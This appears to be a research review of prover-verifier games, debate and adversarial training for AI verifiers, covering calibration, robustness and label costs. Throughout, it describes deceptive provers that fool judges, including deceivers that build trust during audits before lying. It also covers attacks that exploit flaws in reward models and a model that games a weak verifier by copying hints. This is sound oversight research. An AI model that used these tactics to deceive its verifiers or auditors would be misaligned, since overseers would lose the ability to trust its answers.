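As an example with invented numbers, let h = 0.9, a = 0.9, b = 0.2 and d = 0.3, and let half of the training arguments be deceptive. Out of 1,000 arguments, 405 right ones pass, along with 10 of the helpful prover's mistakes and 150 deceptive arguments. The verifier learns to give a passing argument a confidence of 405/565, or 0.72, and a failing argument a confidence of 45/435, or 0.10.

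The verifier keeps stating these two figures after training, but they may no longer be true:

| Deceptive share in use | Deceptive pass rate | Passing arguments that are right | Failing arguments that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (as in training) | 0.3 | 72% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.3 | 97% | 51% |
| 90% | 0.3 | 23% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 47% | 33% |

When deception is rare, the verifier's confidence is far too low. It gives the arguments it rejects only a 10% chance of being right, but half of them are. When deception is common, its confidence is far too high, and more than three quarters of the answers it rates above 50% are wrong.

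The last row shows the effect of a stronger deceptive prover. If training includes this prover, the verifier assigns a confidence of 0.47 to an argument that passes the checks. That is close to the base rate of 0.45, the share of all answers that are right, so passing the checks is almost no evidence for an answer. The verifier is calibrated but nearly useless. Anil and colleagues describe a similar verifier, which outputs the base rate when the prover commits first and sends no information. If the stronger prover appears only after training, the verifier still assigns 0.72 to a passing argument.

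The deceptive share γ and the rate d at which deceptive arguments pass affect confidence in a passing argument only through the product d × γ/(1 − γ). A deceptive share of 10% with a pass rate of 0.9 therefore has the same effect as a share of 50% with a pass rate of 0.1. In both cases, 87% of passing arguments are right, so someone who checks only passing arguments can't tell a few strong deceivers from many weak ones. Among failing arguments, 50% are right in the first case and 8% in the second.

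The verifier's best confidence also depends on the helpful prover's strength. If only 45% of the helpful prover's right answers pass the checks instead of 90%, the best confidence at an even split falls from 0.72 to 0.56, even though the deceptive prover has not improved.

In these games, training changes the deceptive prover's strength. Each new deceptive prover raises the pass rate after the verifier's confidence is set, so that confidence is always a round out of date. The mix of provers in the training pool affects how far it lags. Kirchner and colleagues gave each earlier round an equal share. Kim and Lee doubled the weight with each round, so by round 4 the newest provers supplied 16/31 of the pool, or about 52%.

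### Correcting for a different mix

If only the mix has changed, the verifier doesn't need retraining. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, describe a simple correction, often called prior-shift correction. It converts the stated probability to odds and rescales them:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

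In the example, a confidence of 0.72 means odds of 2.53 to 1. When the deceptive share falls from 50% to 1%, the base rate rises from 0.45 to 0.89, and the base-rate odds rise from 0.82 to 8.17. The corrected odds are then about 25 to 1, a probability of 0.96, while the true probability is 0.97. At a deceptive share of 90%, the corrected and true probabilities are both 0.23.

A small error remains because "wrong answers" combines the helpful prover's mistakes with the deceptive arguments. The two groups have different pass rates, and their proportions have changed. A verifier that estimated separate probabilities for each group and for correct answers could correct for this exactly.

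The correction works only if each kind of argument still passes as often as it did in training. If the deceptive pass rate rises from 0.3 to 0.9 while the share stays at 50%, the base rate is still 0.45, so the correction changes nothing. The verifier still outputs 0.72 when the true figure is 0.47.

Saerens and colleagues also give a method for when the new base rate is unknown. It averages the classifier's probabilities over new, unlabelled cases, uses the average as the base rate, corrects the probabilities, and repeats until the figures stop changing. Against a stronger deceiver, this method does worse than no correction. The share of arguments that pass rises from 56.5% to 86.5%, and the method attributes the whole increase to more right answers. It settles on a base rate of 0.94 and raises the confidence in a passing argument to 0.98, so the deceiver's success makes its arguments look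 more trustworthy.

To detect the change, someone has to check a fresh sample of the current provers' answers against trusted labels. Developers could also publish separate pass rates for helpful and deceptive provers instead of a single confidence figure. A user who expected an even split between the two, but thought the deceptive pass rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, could then calculate that a passing argument has a 47% to 72% chance of being right.

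### Deceivers that earn trust first

A fresh sample helps only if the deceiver behaves the same way whether or not people are checking. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the economist Joel Sobel analyses a decision-maker who repeatedly receives information from someone who may be a friend or an enemy. Accurate information builds trust, so an enemy has a reason to tell the truth at first and lie only when the stakes are high enough to justify losing that trust.

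Suppose an operator thinks a new prover is equally likely to be helpful or deceptive. The operator expects a helpful prover to be right 90% of the time and a deceptive one 30% of the time. After ten right answers in a row, the odds that the prover is helpful are 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. But if a deceptive prover would also be right 90% of the time at first, to build trust, the ten answers should leave the odds even.

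The verifiers in these games mostly judge each argument separately and keep no record of past provers, so a deceiver can't build up trust with them. But it can build up trust with the people who estimate γ. If they audit a period when the deceiver rarely lies and find that 1% of arguments are deceptive, they will raise the verifier's confidence from 0.72 to 0.96, just when the deceiver has most to gain from lying. Training doesn't prepare the verifier for this. Kirchner and colleagues and Kim and Lee reward the deceptive role for each solution separately, so it has no reason to wait until it is trusted before lying.

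### Why a ranking score is not a probability

All of this assumes the verifier's output is meant to be a probability. Apart from a small penalty on large scores, Kirchner and colleagues' ranking loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two solutions to the same problem. Adding a constant to all the scores for one problem would not change that difference.

Suppose a solution has a probability p of being right. If exactly one of two solutions is right, the odds that it is the first one equal the first solution's odds divided by the second's. The scores V that minimise the ranking loss are therefore

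V = ln[p / (1 − p)] + c

where c can be any number and can differ from problem to problem. The penalty settles the value of c by pulling the average score for each problem towards zero, but this doesn't make the scores probabilities. These invented figures ignore the slight shrinking that the penalty also causes:

| | Chance of being right | Score after centring |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, better solution | 99% | +1.2 |
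| Easy problem, worse solution | 90% | −1.2 |
| Hard problem, better solution | 10% | +1.2 |
| Hard problem, worse solution | 1% | −1.2 |

A verifier score V of +1.2 can belong to a solution that is almost certainly right or to one that is probably wrong. The usual formula, 1/(1 + e^−V), converts this score to a probability of 0.77, which is too low for the first solution and too high for the second.

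A developer could use labelled examples to find how often solutions with each score are right. With equal numbers of easy and hard problems, this would give a score of +1.2 a probability of about 0.55, which is correct on average but badly wrong for each problem.

An advantage of the ranking loss is that the verifier can still pick the best of several solutions when the overall share of right answers to a problem changes. Such a change multiplies every solution's odds by the same factor, which only changes c and leaves the ranking the same. But the verifier's scores don't show whether the best solution is good enough to accept. A stronger deceptive prover can still make the ranking less accurate, because its wrong solutions look more like right ones.

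Kim and Lee used cross-entropy, which does train a verifier to output probabilities. They also penalised the square of the verifier's score, but at the weight they chose, the penalty would lower a confidence of 0.72 by less than 0.002. Neither they nor Kirchner and colleagues reported how well calibrated their verifiers were. Kirchner and colleagues kept right and wrong solutions balanced when they varied the verifier's size, so their results on the capability gap don't show how the mix affects confidence.

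### Calibration of a trained judge

The closest measurement for a trained verifier comes from *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Before training the debaters, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as a judge on human judgements of earlier debates and consultancies. They wanted calibrated probabilities because its confidence would be the debaters' reward.

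Without fine-tuning, the judge was overconfident when asked for a probability. It also agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time, so it must have accepted at least 44% of the wrong answers. Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate and better calibrated on both debates and consultancies. The best probabilities came from the judge's internal probability of naming each debater, not from the confidence it wrote down.

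This shows that training can improve calibration when the two sides are evenly balanced. But the judge stayed fixed while the debaters and consultants trained against it, so it never learned from their improved arguments.

The researchers also tested a way to cancel a judge's tendency to agree with the consultant. The judge heard one consultant for each answer in separate sessions, and the researchers averaged the results. Suppose the judge gives answer A an 80% chance after hearing A's consultant, and answer B a 70% chance after hearing B's. The second result implies a 30% chance for A, so A's average is 55%. Averaging can remove a constant bias towards agreement, but not an error that favours one answer because its consultant is more persuasive.

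### Calibration of human judges

Researchers have measured calibration more often with people. Michael and colleagues scored judges by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Under this rule, a judge who thinks an answer has a 72% chance of being right gets the best expected score by saying 72%. The judges therefore had the same incentive as a verifier trained with cross-entropy, although their reward was a place on a leaderboard.

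These experiments use two common measures of calibration, and lower is better for both. Expected calibration error groups judgements by stated confidence, then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so it also depends on how well the verifier tells right answers from wrong ones.

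| Experiment | Measure | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human arguers | Calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 arguers | Calibration error | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Brier score | 0.231 | 0.335 |

In each comparison, judges were better calibrated in debate than in consultancy, but the difference with GPT-4 is tiny. Michael and colleagues had only 76 to 154 sessions per condition, so their estimates are imprecise. In all four conditions, judges were overconfident when they stated a confidence of 90% or more. In debates between people, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time. Below 90%, judges tended to be underconfident in these debates and overconfident in consultancies with people.

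A verifier can also be well calibrated because it is often undecided. When Michael and colleagues included judgements from every round instead of only the final ones, debates between copies of GPT-4 had the lowest calibration error. They attribute this to the many judgements between 50% and 60%, a range in which judges were better calibrated.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges' Brier score after consultancy was worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always stating 50% confidence. Debate improved calibration, but the judges' score was still 0.231. Since they were right 70.1% of the time after debate, they would have scored better, at 0.21, by always stating 70%. Overconfidence was greatest when judges stated confidence above 80%.

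Consultancy can also reinforce mistakes. Among judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by 20.0% with consultancy and 9.9% with debate.

Poorly calibrated confidence can still help people choose which judgements to trust. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, accuracy after debate was 61.3% across all human judgements in one analysis. It rose to 75.0% among judgements with confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but only 27.6% met that threshold. The scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so a score of 85 didn't necessarily mean that the person expected to be right 85% of the time.

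A skilled deceiver might make confident verdicts less useful. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, one side of most debates used tactics such as jargon, logical fallacies or extra length. These shifted verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only manipulations that changed at least one language model's verdict, so these were probably stronger than a random selection. If such tactics also raise judges' confidence, keeping only the most confident verdicts would favour the side that used them rather than the side that was right.

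### What happens when the arguer gets stronger?

A few experiments vary the arguer's strength but keep the mix the same. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI, describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. This matches the example above, where a higher deceptive pass rate lowers the share of accepted answers that are right.

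In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, when there was no critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell. The judge gave votes rather than probabilities, but anyone who treated the votes as probabilities would have become more confident as the answers got worse.

Human judges also vary in how well they handle deception. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, calibration varied more among the 21 human judges in consultancy than in debate. Nearly all the extra variation came from consultants who argued for the wrong answer. When the consultant argued for the right one, judges' results were similar to those in debate. A calibration figure for consultancy therefore depends heavily on the share of deceptive consultants in the test, which is usually half.

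### Evidence from adversarial training

Adversarial training of image classifiers provides more evidence on training against attacks. The classifier learns from images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause mistakes. This resembles training a verifier on deceptive arguments, but without a helpful prover.

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) compared 71 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary versions of the same models. Most of the ordinary ones were extremely overconfident. The adversarially trained ones were less so, and their confidence was a useful sign of when they were wrong.

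*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a later paper, supports this only in part. With a similar set of models, it found an average calibration error of 0.088 for adversarially trained classifiers and 0.272 for ordinary ones. But across a broader and more varied set, adversarial training made calibration worse. The earlier benefit may depend on which models the researchers compared.

*Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that ordinary classifiers tend to be overconfident about the images that are easiest to attack and well calibrated on those that are hardest to attack. The pattern was weaker on ImageNet, a large image collection, where calibration was relatively good even on the most easily attacked images. If verifiers behave similarly, their confidence will be least reliable on the arguments a deceptive prover is most likely to exploit.

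Poor calibration can also make a model look more robust than it is. Many attacks make small changes to an input and use the resulting changes in the model's output to choose the next ones. These attacks can fail when the model is so overconfident that its output barely changes. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that some adversarial training methods produce this effect. Dividing a model's raw scores by a constant, chosen to make its probabilities fit held-out data, made several overconfident models significantly easier to attack.

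A deceptive prover learns from the verifier's scores, so it could face the same obstacle. Kim and Lee's method offers some protection because it converts the scores to log odds and rescales them to have the same spread within each group of solutions. Making the verifier uniformly more confident therefore doesn't change the prover's reward. In other games, researchers could test for the problem by recalibrating the verifier before attacking it.

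### Models that read mixed documents

Retrieval experiments come closest to varying the mix directly, by having a language model answer questions from a set of documents, some of them misleading. But the models weren't trained as verifiers, and the experiments measure the models' accuracy, not their confidence.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, gave Llama-3.3-70B 200 ambiguous questions, each with two right answers and one document supporting each. They then added one to three documents that supported a wrong answer, raising the misleading share from a third to 60%. To score, the model had to give both right answers and no wrong ones. As misinformation increased, the scores of two standard methods each fell by 46%. A third method, in which a separate copy of the model defended each document in a debate, also lost accuracy but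 did better than the others throughout.

Even when all the documents were accurate, scores fell by up to 8% if one right answer had a single supporting document and the other had up to three, because the models tended to leave out the answer with less support. An untrained reader may therefore treat the number of documents as evidence, and a deceiver can exploit this by supplying more.

A single strong document can also outweigh what a model already knows. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 on neutrally worded questions about medical treatments. The model answered correctly 88.9% of the time with no document, 98.2% with a helpful one and 37.7% with a harmful one written by a person. Of the document types tested, those that a language model wrote from scratch to support the wrong answer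 led to the lowest accuracy.

Amirshahi and colleagues also tested different mixes and kinds of deception. The model reads ten passages, either eight helpful and two misleading or the reverse, and they repeat the test with each kind of misleading document. The larger group always comes first, so the test can't separate the effect of the mix from the effect of the order. Overall, they found that including helpful evidence can preserve accuracy when some documents are deceptive.

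No study described here trains a verifier while varying both the deceptive share and the deceptive prover's strength, and measures the verifier's calibration. Such an experiment would train verifiers with cross-entropy at several mixing ratios, against deceptive provers of several strengths, and test each verifier on every combination of ratio and strength. Until someone runs it, the formula can predict which way confidence should move, but not how closely a trained language model's confidence will match that prediction.

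## Does the robustness hold against deceivers not met in training?

A verifier in use may face deceptive provers that are stronger than the ones it trained against, or that deceive in ways it has never seen. Researchers training image classifiers faced a similar problem years earlier, and found that training against attacks mainly protects a classifier from those kinds of attack and can make it less accurate on ordinary images.

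### The precedent of image classifiers

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, compared 32 attacks of five types. Some slightly altered pixel values, while the "elastic" type warped the image by moving pixels. They trained classifiers against each type at several strengths, then attacked every classifier with every type. Training against strong elastic attacks made classifiers better at resisting those attacks but worse at resisting all the others. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), they built a broader test with four new attacks and found that existing defences gave little protection against attacks absent from training.

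Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, show how such a trade-off can arise. In their model, each input has one strong feature that matches the label, for example, 95% of the time, and many weak features that are each only slightly correlated with it. Added together, the weak features can be right more than 99% of the time. Tiny changes to every feature can overturn this sum but not the strong feature, and one large change can do the opposite. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can do better than guessing on average across the two attacks. The example also shows why robustness can reduce ordinary accuracy, since a classifier that resists the tiny changes by using only the strong feature is limited to 95%.

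On real images, training against several attacks at once usually raised the error rate by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with training against each one alone. One classifier of handwritten digits seemed to resist all three types of attack it had trained against, but its accuracy fell to 52% under attacks that worked differently. For two of the three types, training had only disrupted the original attacks' search for changes that would fool the classifier, which overconfidence can also do.

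In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) found that adversarial training works better against a single alteration that has to fool the classifier on many images than against alterations tailored to each image. Something similar may be true of Kirchner and colleagues' arithmetic verifiers, because attackers succeeded against them only by finding a fairly general exploit.

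Verifiers don't have to face the same trade-off, because one that correctly checks whether each step follows from the last would reject every kind of false step. But a verifier with limited capacity may rely on partial checks, and learning to catch one kind of error could then make it worse at catching another.

### An early test with language

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to check sentences that a language model added to story excerpts and block any that introduced an injury. Contractors wrote examples with injuries that the classifier missed, and GPT-3 paraphrased them. The contractors then found more with a tool that highlighted the words influencing the classifier and suggested replacements. These three sources supplied about 11% of the final classifier's 166,210 training examples. The researchers kept the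 amount of data the same by removing one ordinary example for each one they added.

| Average time for a contractor to find a failure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Training did not worsen the classifier's ordinary performance. Every version missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries in a random test set and blocked about a quarter of the harmless sentences. Attacks that beat the final version worked nearly as well on earlier versions, so training had probably not created new weaknesses.

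However, the classifiers had been trained on examples from both kinds of attack in the table. When the researchers themselves attacked the classifiers, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, partly because they used different strategies.

The random test set is also too small to show high reliability. The classifier missed two of 2,447 injuries, so its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3%. To show that it misses fewer than one injury in a million, it would have to catch about three million in a row. Only 2.4% of the test sentences contained an injury, so a test that large would need more than 120 million sentences.

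Redwood Research, which ran the project, had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. Its follow-up post, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), was much more pessimistic than the paper. According to the post, the project "fell well short" of its target, and adversarial training neither lowered the random failure rate nor eliminated highly egregious failures. The researchers thought poor training choices could explain the results, so they didn't take them as proof that the approach fails. Redwood also added a note to its original announcement saying the tone had been too positive for such weak results.

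### Three systems from 2025

Later systems replaced the human attackers with a trained model. Three systems from 2025 trained a judge against a model that generates errors, then tested the judge on unfamiliar material.

#### SPC

In SPC, the game in which a "sneaky generator" corrupts one step of a correct solution, Chen and colleagues started both players from the same 7-billion-parameter model. They first taught the generator five types of error: faulty logic, miscalculation, misread conditions, misused rules and a wrong approach. They took the correct steps from solutions in which three ordinary models had reached the right answer.

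The critic's average score on ProcessBench, a collection of human-labelled reasoning steps, rose from 70.8% to 77.7% after two rounds. Two other collections, PRM800K and DeltaBench, have separate results for correct and wrong steps. PRM800K also supplied the critic's initial training data, and DeltaBench contains much longer chains of reasoning than the critic saw in training.

| Critic | PRM800K: correct steps accepted | PRM800K: errors caught | DeltaBench: correct steps accepted | DeltaBench: errors caught |
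|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 67.8% | 74.2% | 45.9% | 64.0% |
| After round 1 | 59.4% | 86.1% | 68.4% | 49.3% |
| After round 2 | 74.8% | 76.9% | 68.2% | 52.8% |

The critic's score on DeltaBench, averaged over correct and wrong steps, rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, which Chen and colleagues present as evidence that the critic generalises to long reasoning. But the average hides a rise in the share of errors the critic missed, from 36% to 47%. Although it became better at telling correct steps from wrong ones, it also became more lenient, so its soundness on unfamiliar reasoning got worse.

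In one experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the opponent's strength relative to the critic. After the first round, the generator fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on those games lowered the ProcessBench score from 76.8% to 72.0%. The same generator fooled the original critic 32.5% of the time, and training on those games gave the final score of 77.7%. They suggest that a critic learns little from an opponent it nearly always beats.

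They didn't test different shares of correct steps. They balanced the critic's training data between critiques that reached the right verdict and critiques that reached the wrong one, but that balance doesn't set the mixing ratio.

#### Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models

Juneja and colleagues also have a generator corrupt correct steps, but with a different payoff:

| Generator's step | Verifier's verdict | Generator's payoff |
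|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepts | +1 |
| Wrong | Rejects | 0 |
| Still correct | Either | −1 |

A program checks whether the step is wrong by comparing it with the reference solution. A detected error still gets a higher reward than a correct step, so the generator is rewarded for making errors even before it can hide them. A similar reward may have encouraged author cues in the arithmetic experiment. The risk of such cues is probably smaller here, because the program also requires the corrupted step to stay close to the original in length and wording.

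Half of the verifier's training data consists of correct steps from the reference solutions in MATH, a collection of competition problems. Juneja and colleagues tested the verifier by using it to guide four larger models, which could retry steps it rejected. The comparison below is with ReST-MCTS, the strongest baseline verifier, whose training labels came from a search procedure without an adversary. The averages are calculated from each model's scores.

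| Test problems | Average change in accuracy, in percentage points | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500, the same kind as in training | −0.9 | −1.8 to 0 |
| JEEBench | +3.1 | +1.2 to +4.7 |
| OlympiadBench | +5.2 | +3.7 to +6.4 |
| AIME25 | +2.6 | +1.3 to +3.5 |
| AMC | +1.6 | −0.4 to +3.3 |

The gains were therefore largest on unfamiliar problems, the opposite of what the image experiments might suggest. The verifier also beat this baseline by 1.2 to 1.7 points on SciBench, a set of science problems. However, these problems tested it on the mistakes that models make while trying to be right, which is a different challenge from facing an unfamiliar deceiver.

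The verifier still repeatedly missed cases where a solution used a theorem without meeting its conditions. In one, the solution applied a test for alternating series to a series whose terms don't alternate in sign. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator struggled to produce errors of this kind, so the verifier had little practice at catching them. If they are right, these failures fall in the gap that the equilibrium proof leaves when a prover can't write every wrong solution.

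They tested removing parts of the optimisation method and changing the size of each model, but they did not test removing the reference steps or changing their share.

#### Adv-RM

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) deals with open-ended requests, which have no recorded right answer. A reward model scores responses to these requests, and developers train language models to earn high scores from it. The paper's system, Adv-RM, trains an attacker to find bad responses that the reward model scores too highly.

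Without an answer key, the attacker needs another sign that a response is bad, so Bukharin and colleagues use a second reward model. Let R₁ be the score from the model under attack and R₂ the score from the other one. The attacker's reward is

R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above the average for ordinary responses

R₁ − C otherwise

Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12 and chose C so that a response that falls below the average always earns less. The attacker therefore looks for responses that the first model rates above average and the second rates very low. The researchers acknowledge that it can't find flaws that both models share.

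The attacks exposed different flaws in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the request, another to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Attacks found against one model had little or no effect on the others, so a developer can't show that a verifier is robust by testing it only with attacks that worked on another model.

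To train a more robust reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each successful attack with a better response and added about 1,000 of these pairs to the ordinary training data. The better responses came from a fine-tuned model that had not been trained to convince the reward model. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

A more independent test trained a language model on the new reward model's scores. The language model had no instructions to deceive, but it would exploit any flaw that raised its score. Its responses kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. This is good evidence of robustness beyond the original attack, although the language model, like the original attacker, was trained by reinforcement learning to get high scores.

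Of the three systems, only Adv-RM has an experiment that varies the amount of adversarial data. About 1,000 pairs gave the best results, and more pairs gave worse results, possibly because the attacks were too alike and the reward model overfitted to them. The experiment never removed the good responses.

None of the three systems trains a helpful prover or tests what happens without correct examples. Their results support training a judge on errors that adapt to it, but provide no evidence on whether a helpful prover makes the judge more robust.

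### Why a low fooling rate isn't a bound

In the September 2026 stress test from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Haiku 4.5 could question the prover about each GPQA Diamond problem for up to 12 rounds. Without special training, it accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs against the simple deceiver and 18 of 198 against the strategic one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.307).

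Haiku did worse with the same prover's honest mistakes. When Sonnet 4.6 was trying to answer correctly, Haiku accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 wrong initial answers (15%) without a change. This is probably because honest mistakes cluster on hard questions, while the deceivers also had to defend wrong answers to easy ones. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of wrong initial answers and only 25% of right ones. The fooling rate therefore depends heavily on the questions, and an adaptive deceiver could choose questions on which the verifier is easier to fool.

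A deceiver could also try again. The stress test ran each strategy once per question, so a 9% fooling rate has two extreme explanations:

- **Every question is slightly vulnerable.** If each attempt has an independent 9% chance of success, a deceiver that can make ten attempts succeeds at least once 61% of the time.
- **A few questions are completely vulnerable.** If the strategy always works on 18 questions and never on the rest, further attempts don't help, but a deceiver that finds those 18 can succeed every time.

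A deceiver with access to the verifier, or to a good copy of it, could exploit either weakness. It could also learn a strategy that neither set of instructions described. Soundness depends on the most successful strategy a deceiver could use, so the success rate of any one strategy is only a lower bound on the verifier's vulnerability. A larger sample would measure that rate more precisely, but the rate would still be only a lower bound.

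The attacks in the Adv-RM experiments show how large the gap can be. People judged whether each attack had made the reward model prefer the worse of two responses:

| Reward model | Replacing words with synonyms | Training a model on its scores for too long | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 13% | 24% | 83% |
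| Nemotron, 340 billion | 18% | 18% | 79% |

Anyone who had tried only the first two methods would have concluded that these models resist at least three-quarters of attacks.

### What a convincing test needs

The test should freeze the verifier and train new attackers against it, as Anil and colleagues did on toy tasks and Kirchner and colleagues did with arithmetic. The attackers should differ in more than their reward, and could include models from other families, search algorithms, and people with tools like those in the injury project.

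Researchers should leave some kinds of error out of the verifier's training and test it on those. With SPC's five types, for example, they could train five critics, each without a different type, and attack each critic with the type it hadn't seen. They should also try combinations of types, because Tramèr and Boneh found that mixing two kinds of image attack could do more damage than either alone.

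Researchers can check that the attackers are strong enough by running the same attacks on a verifier trained with the same amount of data but no deceptive arguments. If the attacks also fail against that verifier, the test can't show that adversarial training helped. A comparison with a verifier trained without the helpful prover would show what that prover contributes.

Researchers should report the attacks' success rate at several attack budgets, because robustness to a brief attack may disappear under a longer one. They should make repeated attempts on each question and report both the average success rate and the share of questions on which at least one attempt succeeded. They should also report how often the verifier rejects correct answers.

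The labels must come from a source that the attack can't fool. When the trained attacker targeted Llama-Nemotron, human judges counted 83% of its attacks as successful, but a language-model judge, Llama 405B, counted only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues warn that the attacks may also fool such judges, which would make a vulnerable verifier look robust.

An attacker that fails in all 300 independent attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 1%, and a different attacker might do much better.

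## What does the method require, and what does it cost?

The method requires trusted labels at every stage of training the verifier and for testing it. It also tends to make the helpful prover less accurate than it could be, and by design it produces a model that is good at deception.

### Two jobs for the labels

Both Kirchner et al. and Hammond and Adam-Day train the verifier in their games on ground-truth labels. They also use the labels to set the provers' rewards, because checking whether a solution fits its prover's role requires knowing whether the answer is right.

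A wrong label distorts both the verifier's training and the prover's rewards. Suppose the true answer to a problem is 45 but the recorded answer is 36. The verifier learns to accept 36, the helpful role earns reward for defending 36, and the deceptive role earns reward for defending 45. Training can probably tolerate a few such mistakes. Some of the problems that ChatGPT generated for the arithmetic experiment may have had wrong answers, but in a preliminary check, verifiers trained on them were about as accurate as verifiers trained on the original problems.

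The need for labels also limits where the method is useful, because a developer who already has a trusted answer to every question can grade answers directly, without a verifier. Kenton and colleagues chose not to train on labels for this reason. A learned verifier is useful for questions without labels, so developers need either a verifier that generalises to those questions or a substitute for the labels.

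### Substitutes for labels

Kirchner and colleagues hope that training on a range of labelled subjects would carry over to unlabelled ones, but they trained on only one dataset. Evidence from other learned judges is mixed. *OSReward* (2026) describes a small model trained to judge whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer. Its resistance to marking failed attempts as successful carried over to three independently built benchmarks, though these also consisted of computer tasks. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, the best checker of translations into formal logic had an AUC of 0.96 on one unfamiliar style and 0.64 on another.

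Another substitute is consistency. The model answers a question several times, and the most common answer serves as the label. *Co-RL* (2026) analyses what happens when a model trains on its own majority vote. Let p be the probability that a sampled answer is right. In a simplified model, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = η p(1 − p) G(p)

where η is the learning speed and G has the same sign as p − ½. With three samples per question, G(p) = √2 p(1 − p)(2p − 1). Training therefore pushes p towards 1 if it starts above a half and towards 0 if it starts below.

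For example, suppose a model is right 60% of the time on each of 70 questions and 40% of the time on each of 30 others. As it settles on one answer to each question, it becomes fully confident and its accuracy rises from 54% to 70%. If 40 questions are of the first kind and 60 are of the second, it also becomes fully confident, but its accuracy falls from 48% to 40%.

In practice, the model also uses the same weights for every question, which can make matters worse. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), when a bias affects all answers in the same way, every question reinforces it at once. In the extreme, the model gives the same answer to every question. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) also examines whether the errors in the votes share a component across whole batches of questions.

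He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that accuracy rose and then fell with every reward of this kind they tested. When it fell depended mainly on the model's initial state. Accuracy did not collapse with small training sets, even when the model's first preferences were all wrong.

A few true labels can help, but it's hard to choose which questions to label. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the selection method that substantially reduced collapse depended on whether the majority vote was correct, which a developer without labels wouldn't know. In a two-prover game, a wrong majority vote would also reverse the provers' roles, as in the example with 36 and 45.

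The remaining option is to reward provers only for convincing a judge. Kenton and colleagues did this in their debate experiment, where accuracy fell without a critic but stayed near its peak with one. Their judge could already solve about two-thirds of the problems, so it's unclear how well this would work with a judge that knew much less.

They also tested whether labels would produce a better critic. Bob, the critic, could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the weaker judge to the correct verdict.

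### What the training record can't reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a developer without labels can't rely on the training logs alone to reveal that the verifier is accepting wrong answers. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains a model on the verdicts of an automated check. They assume that the check stays fixed and accepts every right answer, but may also accept some wrong ones.

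Two cases could have the same questions, model and verdicts even if every accepted answer were right in the first and some were wrong in the second. Training depends only on the verdicts, so it proceeds the same way and leaves the same record in both. A monitor that uses only the record must therefore raise the alarm equally often in both, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. Moya and colleagues also prove that no correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without sometimes reducing the number of right answers.

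A person who reads the solutions, or a model that can solve the problems, may still spot the errors, because each has information about correctness that the verdicts don't contain. The theorem only rules out getting that information by collecting more verdicts from the same verifier.

Moya and colleagues showed the problem with a small language model that had to replace a string of digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was correct in those two places and wrong in earlier ones, so copying the hint earned full reward. By the end of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test problems, but only 2.2% were right.

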